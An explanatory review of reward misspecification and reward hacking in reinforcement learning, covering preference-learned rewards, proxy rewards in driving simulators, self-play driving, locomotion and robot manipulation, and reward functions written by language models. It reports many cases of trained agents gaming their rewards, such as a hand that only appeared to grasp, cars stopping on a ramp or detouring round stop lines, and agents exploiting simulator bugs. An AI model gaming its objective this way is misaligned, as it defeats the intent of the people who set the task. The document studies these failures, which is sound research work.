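*Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 OpenAI post by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, describes a simulated robot hand that learned to appear to grasp an object instead of grasping it. The hand moved between the object and the camera, and raters judged these clips to be successful. The reward function fitted their judgements, but the model of the raters wrongly assumed that they could see what had happened. More ratings from the same camera angle would have repeated the error. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

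Accurate ratings can also produce a bad reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) removed human error by having a program compare trajectories using a known true reward. They used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They trained each reward function on more than 52,000 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

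| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, for instance, almost every example brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The right reward for position is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward was closer to −d, which ranks positions in front of the mouth in the same order. But when the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, −|d| is −20 and −d is +20, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

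In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward ranked ordinary examples of a folded arm below successful reaches, but it gave a very high score to folding and spinning together. To check whether poor training was to blame, Tien and colleagues compared the spinning policy with a successful one under the learned reward. The spinning policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so the problem was the reward.

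The true reward for reaching depended on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. Removing these irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy. Accuracy on new comparisons poorly predicted how good the policy would be, and some reward functions with more than 99% accuracy still led to bad policies. The new comparisons came from the same collection of trajectories as the old ones, so they barely tested the unusual behaviour that training would produce.

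Tien and colleagues suggest covering a wider range of behaviour and asking for more comparisons as the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues had already found that when they collected all the comparisons at the start, rather than during learning, agents sometimes learned strange behaviour, such as playing endless rallies in the video game Pong without trying to score.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for a learned reward that relies on patterns that happen to hold in its training data. An agent can make the same kind of mistake even when its reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, and agents can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. Correcting the reward function wouldn't help that agent, but training it with coins in other places might.

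## Training experiments in driving simulators

In a simulator, researchers can define a true reward, train a program on a different reward, called a proxy, and score the program on both. Pan and colleagues did this in 2022 with nine proxies in four settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting.

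| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
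| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk but not expense | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward. In four of those cases, networks behaved acceptably up to a certain size, but above that size their behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply.

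### The car on the ramp

In one traffic task, cars on a ramp have to join a busy highway. A neural network controls some of the cars, and a standard formula for human driving controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

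A made-up example shows why this is advantageous. Suppose 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have 2 km to go, and a car that hasn't arrived after ten minutes counts as having taken ten minutes.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the highway cars | 25 m/s | 28 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed (proxy) | 24.5 m/s | 26.6 m/s |
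| Average commute | 83 s | 98 s |

A stationary car is only one of the 20 cars included in the average speed, and here the other 19 drive fast enough to more than offset it. However, the stationary car's commute keeps getting longer while it is stopped.

Stopping a car takes no skill, so the larger networks were presumably better at discovering that stopping increases the proxy reward. Pan and colleagues also kept the network the same size and gave the program finer control over acceleration. The proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell, so anyone watching only the proxy would have missed the decline. The sudden changes also make testing harder, because a developer who extrapolated from several small networks would have expected the larger ones to merge into traffic.

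### Correlations, and the proxies that did no harm

Pan and colleagues tested whether the harmful proxies were only weakly related to the true reward. They ran each policy 30 times and calculated the correlation between its proxy and true returns, using a policy from the first 1% of training and the one that later scored highest on the proxy. Most of the correlations were clearly positive, even for harmful proxies, although they were lower for the later policies. The only negative correlation came from using average speed as the proxy in the merging task.

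This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 30 runs of one policy differ only by chance. The correlation shows whether runs that happen to score well on one measure also score well on the other, but not what happens when training changes the policy. The correlation also depends on whose driving supplies the data, as Laidlaw and colleagues' example of the blocked ramp showed.

Four proxies did no harm, including one that seems to work against the true reward, which was the game score. In Riverraid a player scores by destroying enemies, but this proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The game score still went up with larger networks, because they steered better, survived longer and so collected points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without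 firing.

The other Riverraid proxy caused no harm in the comparison of network sizes. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the proxy and true rewards rose together for a while, and then the true reward fell. A "no" in the table therefore means only that they saw no harm at the network sizes they tried.

### Cars that learn from one another

In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, most cars followed a fixed formula. In self-play, every car runs the policy being trained, so the cars learn by interacting with one another, without recordings of human drivers. The largest demonstration, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025), uses Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users.

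Gigaflow's reward is the sum of several rewards and penalties. A car gains reward for reaching waypoints and its destination, making forward progress, and keeping to the centre and direction of its lane. It loses reward for collisions (more at high speed), leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration, reversing, and crossing a stop line at a red light. It also receives a small penalty at every step, which the designers removed for stationary cars so that cars would wait more patiently at junctions.

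Each car draws its own reward weights at random at the start of an attempt, and the network receives them as part of its input. Some cars therefore drive cautiously, others often run lights, and a few drive against the traffic. A single network learns to drive under all these reward functions, and the user picks the weights afterwards, which postpones the problem of choosing them. The random weights also expose every car to others that drive badly.

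Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks without training on any of them. One, CARLA, is a 3D simulator with long routes and staged hazards. The others, nuPlan and Waymax, use short scenes from recorded traffic.

In Gigaflow's own simulator, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. The comparison is loose because the simulated cars shared the road only with copies of themselves, all with weights that put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training.

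When failures are this rare, faults in the simulator start to matter. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that rare bugs came to dominate the recorded collisions and off-road events, so they watched videos to separate coding errors from bad driving. Some cars were recorded as leaving the road because of gaps of under a millimetre between neighbouring lanes in the map. On Waymax the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault, which may well be right, although they were assessing a policy they had developed themselves.

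The designers also limited every red light in training to ten seconds, because discounting can make running a longer light worth more than waiting. Suppose the rest of a trip is worth 1 at the moment the car moves off, the penalty for running the light is 0.5, and γ is 0.99 for each step of 0.3 seconds. Running the light is then worth 0.5. Waiting ten seconds is worth about 0.72, so the car waits, but waiting a minute is worth only 0.13, so the car runs the light. The designers could have raised the penalty instead of shortening the lights. They report that the trained cars also waited at the longer red lights in the benchmarks.

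### Red lights in Tartu

A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia wants to put a self-play policy into a real car. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two networks on a detailed map of Tartu, with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. On CARLA's standard test routes, the better-studied network had a driving score of 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow, and ran red lights more than a hundred times as often as Gigaflow did.

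The researchers then inspected 110 of the red-light violations by hand. In about 84% of them, the light had changed after the car crossed the stop line. The training simulator penalises a car only if its body overlaps a red stop line. CARLA also records a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light turns red. The cars had never been penalised for this, and a driver in that position would often do best to carry on. Most of the violations therefore reflect the difference between the two rules more than reckless driving.

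The remaining 16% are cases of reward hacking. In the training simulator, a stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction. The car moved into the oncoming lane, went around the end of the line, and ran the red light without a penalty.

The reason may lie in the published weights. In testing, Sisask and colleagues set each penalty to its maximum, so the penalty for crossing a red line was 1. The penalty for driving straight against a lane's direction was about 0.025 per tenth of a second, or 0.5 for two seconds, assuming that the simulator measures the car's angle relative to the lane it is in. Leaving aside the risk of a collision, a detour through the oncoming lane therefore incurred a smaller penalty than crossing the line if it lasted less than four seconds. In training, the penalty for the detour was often smaller still, because half the cars were assigned a wrong-way penalty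 no more than a tenth as large.

Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, although its reward was very similar, as far as Sisask and colleagues can tell. The ten-second limit doesn't explain this, since the lights in the Tartu simulator also changed within ten seconds. But Gigaflow's network was about ten times larger and trained on 9,500 years of simulated driving, compared with 57 years for the Tartu network that ran the red lights. Gigaflow had also trained on versions of CARLA's own maps, and it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

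In the Tartu study the weaker learner cheated, whereas Pan and colleagues found the opposite. The two results can be consistent, because a stronger learner is more likely to stop on the ramp if doing so scores best on the proxy, but will give up the detour round the stop line if detouring scores worse than waiting. The Tartu study doesn't report the proxy returns of waiting and detouring, so it's unclear whether detouring scored worse there.

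### Stop signs and right of way

The Tartu cars also ignored stop signs, for a simpler reason. The city's map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common there, so the researchers treated them all as yield signs and gave no penalty for driving past. They reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

- In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car had to deal with.
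- In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Because collisions lowered their reward, the cars learned to avoid them at stop signs without being rewarded for obeying the signs. Stop signs also settle who goes first, and the cars did not learn this. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, no cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

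This works as long as every car has the same habits. Human drivers would expect the car on the side road to wait for the one on the main road, but a reward for avoiding crashes treats all conventions equally, provided that every car follows the same one. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce effective but alien conventions that are incompatible with people. The Tartu group is considering human data for the same reason, since they have yet to find a general rule for detecting whether a car has yielded. Other repairs look easier. The group suggests penalising any car that drives through a junction on red, whichever lane it uses, and any car that passes a pedestrian who is waiting to cross.

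The Tartu study varied the weights from car to car, so it also shows how much their exact values matter. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25, on a scale that ran to 1, made no difference. Similarly, a wide range of horn penalties led to the same behaviour. Collisions were different because they involve two drivers. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 took part in 49% of crashes, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. A high collision weight did little to protect a car from these low-weight cars.

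### One thing to collect

Both self-play rewards add up many terms. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue that such sums create traps for the learner. Their main example is Roach, an earlier program for CARLA. Its reward has terms for matching the speed, position and direction that hand-written rules recommend.

At a red light, the recommended speed is zero, so a car earns the full speed reward by standing still. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some partly trained cars therefore stayed where they were when the light turned green and waited for the next red. They missed a few seconds of reward but avoided the risk of a crash. Many eventually learned to move when the light turned green, but still tended to slow down as they approached a green light.

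CaRL's reward for each step is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T,

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls below 1 when the car breaks a soft rule. Breaking a hard rule, such as by hitting something or leaving the road, ends the attempt. T is an extra charge of 1 if the attempt ends in a collision or at a red light, and is otherwise 0.

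Suppose a car covers 0.1% of its route in one step while driving 4 km/h over the limit. The speeding factor falls steadily from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it, so it is 0.5 here and halves the car's reward from 0.1 to 0.05. A parked car earns nothing, however well it is positioned in its lane, because the factors multiply its progress, which is zero. If the terms were added instead, it would still be rewarded for its position and direction. The total reward is also limited to 100, so a car can't earn more by waiting for another red light.

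Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards at two mini-batch sizes. The mini-batch size is the number of simulated steps the learner averages over each time it adjusts the network. Large mini-batches are useful because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. The figures are driving scores out of 100, with the standard deviation across five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
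|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum of terms) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the cars trained on Roach's reward got stuck not driving on many routes, which still earned them reward for position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes some of the randomness that would otherwise help a learner escape bad habits.

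The simple reward was clearly worse at the smaller size, and its best result beat Roach's best by only 4 points, which is within the spread between runs. Its advantage was that it allowed further scaling. Increasing the training data from 10 million steps to 300 million, with a mini-batch of 16,384, raised CaRL's score from 31 to 64. The original Roach scored 22, but CaRL also had thirty times as much data and a wider view of the road, so the reward alone doesn't explain the 42-point difference.

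CaRL's reward is simple only in that it has a single source of positive reward. It also has six hard rules and five soft ones, including limits on acceleration and a factor for keeping near the centre of the lane. Without the lane factor, the cars still learned to drive but ignored lanes.

That design barely penalizes a crash late in the route, because the car mainly loses the points for the part it can no longer complete. Ignoring discounting, a car that crashes halfway loses 50 points plus the 1-point crash penalty, while a car that crashes with 1% of the route left loses only 2 points. This caused trouble in nuPlan, where a scene runs for 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. A car that had finished had no route points left to lose, and the trained cars rushed forward and took less care to avoid collisions. The researchers had to add a bonus for every step the car survived,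 worth up to 60 of the 100 points.

### When more terms help

Jaeger and colleagues also found a case in which adding reward terms instead of multiplying them improved the score. nuPlan's metric includes a weighted sum of progress, safe time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. When they replaced the matching factors in their reward with a sum that used the same weights, and doubled the training data, the nuPlan score rose by about 2.5 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra data.

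In preliminary tests, the same change made driving in CARLA worse. A car that doesn't move never speeds or jolts its passengers, so it gets the reward from three of the four terms without driving. This problem mostly doesn't show up in nuPlan because each scene begins with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, and a car that stops may be hit by recorded traffic that doesn't react to it.

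So whether another term helps depends partly on the simulator. A designer can at least work out in advance what a parked car would earn from that term. Gigaflow shows that a reward with many terms can also scale, perhaps because its cars learn under many different weightings. It scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive traffic after about a trillion steps of experience, while CaRL with the added terms scored 93.1 after a billion steps. Jaeger and colleagues consider the overall computing needs similar because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster.

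### Scoring a honk

None of these rewards covers use of the horn. Gu and colleagues test this in SemanticPlan, a set of over 230 staged scenes in which a language model simulates the people on the street. Some scenes call for a honk, such as when tourists swarm around a bus, or when residents are dancing or a cat is sleeping in the road. In others a honk would be offensive or useless, such as when pilgrims kneel in the road or bystanders gather around an injured rider.

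The penalty depends on whom the car honks at and how often:

h = w₁(1 − 0.7^n₁) + w₂(1 − 0.7^n₂) + … , up to a maximum of 1,

where n is the number of honks directed at a person and w is a weight for that person's role. Police officers and injured people have high weights, maintenance workers have medium ones, and ordinary pedestrians have a weight of zero. With a weight of 1, one honk gives a penalty of 0.3 and three give about 0.66. The score for a scene is progress multiplied by (1 − h).

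| Planner | Progress where a honk is needed | Penalty where a honk is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 0.499 | 0.000 |
| With a language model deciding | 0.562 | 0.024 |
| With a language model that can also order a stop | 0.335 | 0.004 |

The basic planner uses a formula to keep its distance and never honks. Its penalty is therefore a perfect 0.000, but this doesn't show that it can tell when to honk. Its progress is only 0.499, so it covers about half the ground it should in the scenes that call for a honk. Progress alone would be misleading too, because Gu and colleagues found that a car that always honks makes better progress in those scenes, even though it would also honk at the pilgrims.

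The language model raised progress by 0.063 and the penalty by 0.024. An average penalty of 0.024 could come from a single honk at a police officer or an injured person in about 8% of the scenes, if such people have a weight of 1. The language model also decided when to change lanes, so it isn't clear how much of the extra progress came from the horn. The version that could order a stop had almost no penalty, but it made less progress than the planner that never honked.

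Even the combined score would make a poor training reward. Honking at ordinary pedestrians carries no penalty, so a car trained on the score would honk at all of them whenever that gained a metre. The score also has no term for disturbing people asleep in the flats above. Gu and colleagues use it only for testing, where these gaps do less damage because no car is being trained to maximise the score.

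### Choosing the true reward

In every experiment here, the researchers or benchmark makers decided what counted as good behaviour. The insulin task shows how much can depend on that decision. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient short of money and used expected cost as the true reward, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. The larger networks did worse by that measure. A patient who could afford the insulin might treat the health-risk proxy as the true reward, in which case only four of the nine proxies would have done harm.

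The choice of true reward matters just as much in driving. All 117 of the Tartu stop-sign violations count if the true reward is obeying the sign, but only about 16 count if it is avoiding danger. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress. Running a red light can therefore lower a car's score on CARLA and raise it on nuPlan.

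Beating a human score on a benchmark does not mean driving better than a human. In nuPlan's reactive traffic, CaRL scores 93 and a replay of the human driver's recorded trip scores about 80, but the replay can't respond when the simulated traffic behaves differently from the original traffic.

Simulators are good for showing that a failure is possible. Once someone has written down both the proxy reward and the intended one, a training run can show that the proxy leads a given learner to park on a ramp, and others can repeat the run with one thing changed. People can accept this result without agreeing on the perfect traffic reward, because hardly anyone wants a car that never leaves the ramp. The less obvious the failure, the more the result depends on the experimenter's own values. For example, more training runs won't show whether the reward should penalize honking at an ordinary pedestrian,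 but asking pedestrians might help answer that.

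## Training experiments in balancing, locomotion and robot control

In the best-known case of reward hacking, OpenAI trained a program in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

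The program found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

OpenAI suggested three remedies: learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate the boat's attempts, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. The post includes no test of them on CoastRunners, and OpenAI warns that the third could go wrong too. If most racing games give only a small penalty for driving off the road, a program might conclude that the penalty should be small elsewhere. The post also doesn't give the number of boats the researchers trained or the number that circled, so the case is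 a first-hand anecdote.

Robot control offers better evidence, because researchers usually publish the reward formula. Many use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and a standard set of jointed figures that must move forward, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a "half-cheetah" and a humanoid.

### A bonus for staying upright

The standard humanoid reward includes a bonus of 5 for every step on which the humanoid has not fallen. Over 1,000 steps, a humanoid that stands still earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying up. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) notes that a humanoid falling forward at the very end earns more than 5,000.

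The method tested in that paper makes small random changes to a policy and moves it towards the changes that raised the return. With the bonus, it produced humanoids that stood still for a thousand steps. Running would earn a higher return, because a running humanoid collects the bonus as well as the reward for speed. But a humanoid that tries to step forward and falls at step 100 loses 4,500 points, so the learner moves back towards standing. The paper calls these policies likely local optima, meaning that no small change improves them, so the fault lies with the learner as well as the reward.

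The researchers subtracted the bonus during training and added it back when they scored the results. The method then reached a score of 6,000 after about 143,000 attempts. The researchers suspect the bonus was meant to help learners that choose their actions partly at random and so never stand quite still.

The bonus also makes scores hard to interpret. Earlier studies counted returns of 2,500 or 5,280 as success on this task, but a humanoid can reach 2,500 by standing for 500 time steps and then collapsing.

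### Speed without running

The half-cheetah has a simpler reward. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) gives it as

r = v − 0.1‖a‖²,

where v is forward speed and a is the list of motor commands. Nothing in the formula concerns posture, and a fall doesn't end the attempt. A cheetah that slides along on its back scores as much as one that runs, if the speed and effort are the same.

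*Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a two-legged walker. Several existing methods first trained the walker on a general objective unrelated to the task, then on forward speed alone. These walkers moved fast by scooting instead of running upright. The paper's method kept its general objective in the second stage and added speed to it, and its walker ran upright about as fast as the fastest of the others. The method also used a different general objective from the others, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the objective in the second stage.

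Designers can also add reward terms by hand. The half-cheetah objective in *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) rewards speed and penalises effort, flipping over, and letting the torso drop below a set height. This approach works for bad gaits that the designer anticipated.

The usual version of one walker task gives a reward only if the figure has passed a line and is standing up. *Direct then Diffuse* (2021) moved the line further away and dropped the standing requirement, and its walker sometimes crawled there. The crawl counted as a success because the experiment tested whether the walker could reach a location.

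Many locomotion tasks prevent scooting by ending the attempt when the torso drops too low. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising behaviour, describes a group that removed this rule from a humanoid task. The group's algorithm searched for varied gaits and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. In one gait, the humanoid moved forward without its feet ever touching the ground, which the researchers had assumed was impossible. It fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. This case is also an anecdote, based on the researchers' own recollection.

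### A brick above the table

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated arm that had to stack one Lego brick on another. The reward at each step was 0.125 if the fingers were near the first brick, 0.25 if that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 if the bricks were stacked. The researchers used height to detect a grasp, reasoning that only a brick in the arm's grip could be that high.

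The arm learned to flip the brick instead, because the code measured the height of the wrong point on it. Suppose the brick is 5 cm long and the code measures the height of one end. Tipping the brick onto its other end raises that point to 5 cm while the brick stays on the table. As with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp, the measured signal normally accompanies a grasp but doesn't require one. The obvious fix is to measure a better point.

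In another failure, the arm held the brick and never stacked it. Letting go stops the reward of 0.25 per step before the reward of 1 per step begins. If placing the brick takes ten steps with no reward, the arm loses 2.5, then gains an extra 0.75 on every step for which the bricks stay stacked. It therefore recovers the loss within four steps of stacking, and each attempt lasted 150 steps. But until the arm completes a stack, letting go only lowers its reward. The standing humanoid had the same problem, and correcting the reference point would not solve it.

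Two other changes helped: using a reward that rose smoothly as the arm carried the brick towards its destination, and starting attempts partway through the task. When the researchers started attempts at random points along successful runs, the arm learned to stack from the final reward alone, with no grasping reward to exploit. The paper mentions the failures in a single sentence, with a video, and doesn't report how often they occurred.

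### Ending the attempt early

A reward of −1 per step makes dropping the pole the best policy in CartPole. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, studied a less obvious version. Their pendulum starts near upright and has a cost at each step of

α² + wτ²,

where α is its angle from upright, τ is the torque and w is a weight, normally 1. The controller has one adjustable number, θ, and applies a torque of θα. The best value is about −0.1, which pushes against the lean and keeps the pendulum up.

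There is also a false optimum near θ = 0, where the controller saves effort by letting the pendulum hang down. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this to a simulated humanoid that lies on the ground, which can easily happen when effort is penalised too heavily. They removed the hanging solution by ending the attempt whenever the lean exceeded 2 radians, about 115°. That created a new false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum over because each step of leaning is penalised and ending the attempt stops the penalties. A weaker push prolongs the fall and a stronger one uses more torque, so a learner that arrives at 0.5 tends to stay there, even though balancing would give a lower total penalty.

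One repair is a penalty on the final step, and another is a bonus for every step survived. The survival bonus is what left the humanoid standing still, so its size matters. Hämäläinen and colleagues also tried replacing the cost with a reward of e^(−α²) + we^(−τ²), which is never negative, so surviving another step can't lower the total. This removed the false optimum, but the exponential form slowed learning in some of their other tests.

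Rewards learned from demonstrations can have the same fault, even though nobody wrote it into them. In one family of methods, a neural network estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the learner gets a reward calculated from D. A common choice is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus. Another is log D, which is never positive, so it acts as a penalty on every step.

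*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) gives a small example of the first. An expert walks from position 1 to position 2 and then to the goal. A learner can instead go back from position 2 to position 1 once before finishing. With γ = 0.99 and the example's values of D, the expert's route earns about 1.78 and the detour about 2.44. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the learner repeat the rewarded step from position 1 to position 2.

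The negative form has the opposite effect. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this effect termination bias and reports that learners failed on tasks with several ways to end an attempt.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* also tested a reward that contained no information about the expert. With D fixed at 0.5, every action received the same reward, but the hopper still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. A fair score on a task that rewards survival is therefore weak evidence that a method has inferred the right reward.

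They fix this by learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an attempt, so that ending counts as good or bad according to what the expert did. With this change, a simulated robot arm learned to reach and push blocks from human demonstrations. Without the change, and using the always-positive reward, the arm failed even with 600 demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tiny tasks that test for the bias directly. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so an algorithm that always prolongs attempts does well on the first and badly on the second, while one that always cuts them short does the reverse.

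Giving each attempt a fixed length can also cause problems. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot was rewarded mainly for being at a target when the attempt ended, and was penalised throughout, more heavily while it walked. Because discounting shrinks later penalties, the robot learned to wait and then run at the last moment. The researchers added a penalty for stalling.

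### When the simulator is at fault

The simulator worked as intended in all these cases. Dharna and colleagues distinguish them from cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment has a bug or lacks a rule. Fixing a bad reward usually means writing a new one, whereas the other cases require repairing the environment.

Their main example of the second kind is a hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues published in 2020. Two teams of agents moved around a MuJoCo playground with blocks, ramps and movable walls. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden, and seekers for finding them. In early versions the playground had no edge, so the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run backwards with it forever. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

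The agents then found errors in the physics. Seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents propel themselves without touching the ground. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use them. These tricks scored well because they did keep the hiders hidden or help the seekers find them, as the reward required, but they worked only because the simulated physics was wrong.

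Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy. They could have classed the running hiders as a reward fault but chose not to, because the researchers changed both the playground and the reward. They also note that the CoastRunners boat probably would not have circled forever on a course without a lagoon. The label often depends on which repair was easier, so it is more useful for deciding what to change than for assigning blame.

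Changing the reward can also protect against an inaccurate simulator. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalises the work done by a robot's motors. The rate of work is torque times joint speed, which is negative when an outside force turns the joint against the motor. If a motor applies 10 newton-metres while the ground turns the joint the other way at 2 radians per second, the rate is −20 watts, and subtracting it would give the robot a reward of 20. An inaccurate simulation of contact can produce such forces by mistake. The researchers therefore penalise the absolute value, so the same movement receives a penalty of 20. They describe this as a precaution and don't report a robot that exploited the error.

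### How often written rewards fail

Language models now write many reward functions for robots, which makes it possible to count failures. Two systems, Eureka and URDP, generate candidate reward functions with a language model, train policies on them and use the results to improve the candidates. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, examined the reward functions both systems produced for 20 simulated tasks, such as lifting a pot or opening a bottle with a pair of robot hands.

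| System | Exploited | No useful learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 10.4% | 21.2% |
| URDP | 4.7% | 12.6% |

To identify exploitation, the researchers compared the reward and success-rate curves from each training run. They counted a reward function as exploited if the reward rose while success stayed low, and as giving no useful signal if both stayed near zero. In the scissors task, for example, a language model included a reward term for how open the scissors were, and the hands collected that reward by holding them slightly open without completing the task. In the pot task, a term for lifting speed was so noisy that the hands learned nothing.

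These are actual rates, though what they measure is somewhat uncertain. Yang and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for "high" reward or "low" success, and they don't say how many reward functions there were in total. Some of the cases they counted may resemble the arm that held its brick, where the learner got stuck even though finishing the task would have scored higher. The method also misses any policy that passes the success test in an unwanted way, as a scooting walker would if the test checked only distance. Both systems discard poor candidates, so the rate among the reward functions they finally choose is probably lower. The figures come from one language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the paper that reports them proposes a competing method but gives no matching count for it.

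Even so, useless rewards were at least twice as common as exploited ones in both systems. Nobody would collect examples of the useless ones, because the hands fail to learn and the designer tries again.

This is one reason why a collection such as *AI Finds A Way* can't provide a failure rate. Nobody has counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened, and its 26 cases would be 2.6% of a thousand runs but only about one in 400,000 of ten million. The collection also doesn't show which faults are most common, because the selection favours good stories, and a humanoid gliding on its hips is more likely to be included than scissors held slightly open. The cases show that unexpected behaviour occurs in many kinds of system, but not that it is commonplace in modern AI, as Dharna and colleagues describe it, though it may be.

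Retelling also introduces errors. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it through Universe, its software for training agents on many kinds of game. They made this error even though they set out to verify the history of their 26 cases, 16 of which are new first-hand accounts.

### From simulation to real robots

Behaviours that exploit a reward fault could carry over to a real robot, since a real humanoid can stand still and a real arm can hold a brick indefinitely. A policy that relies on a simulator fault, such as one that lets a seeker ride a box by pushing on itself, should stop working because real physics doesn't allow it.

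Some behaviours are possible in both simulation and reality but harmful only in reality. The researchers who trained the stalling robot also had to stop it from jumping or leaning towards its target at the last moment. In simulation the attempt ended and the robot reset before it hit the ground, but a real robot would have crashed.

Yang and colleagues tested reward functions on recordings from a real robot. People operated the robot by remote control and recorded 25 successes and 25 failures at each of three tasks: picking up a cube, lifting a pot and opening scissors. The researchers paired each success with each failure at the same task, making 625 pairs per task, and checked how often a reward function gave the success a higher average reward. Guessing would score 50%. Reward functions that a language model wrote in one pass, without extra guidance, averaged 53.9%, and those written with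 the paper's method averaged 96.5%. One of the unguided functions reached its maximum before the robot had finished the task.

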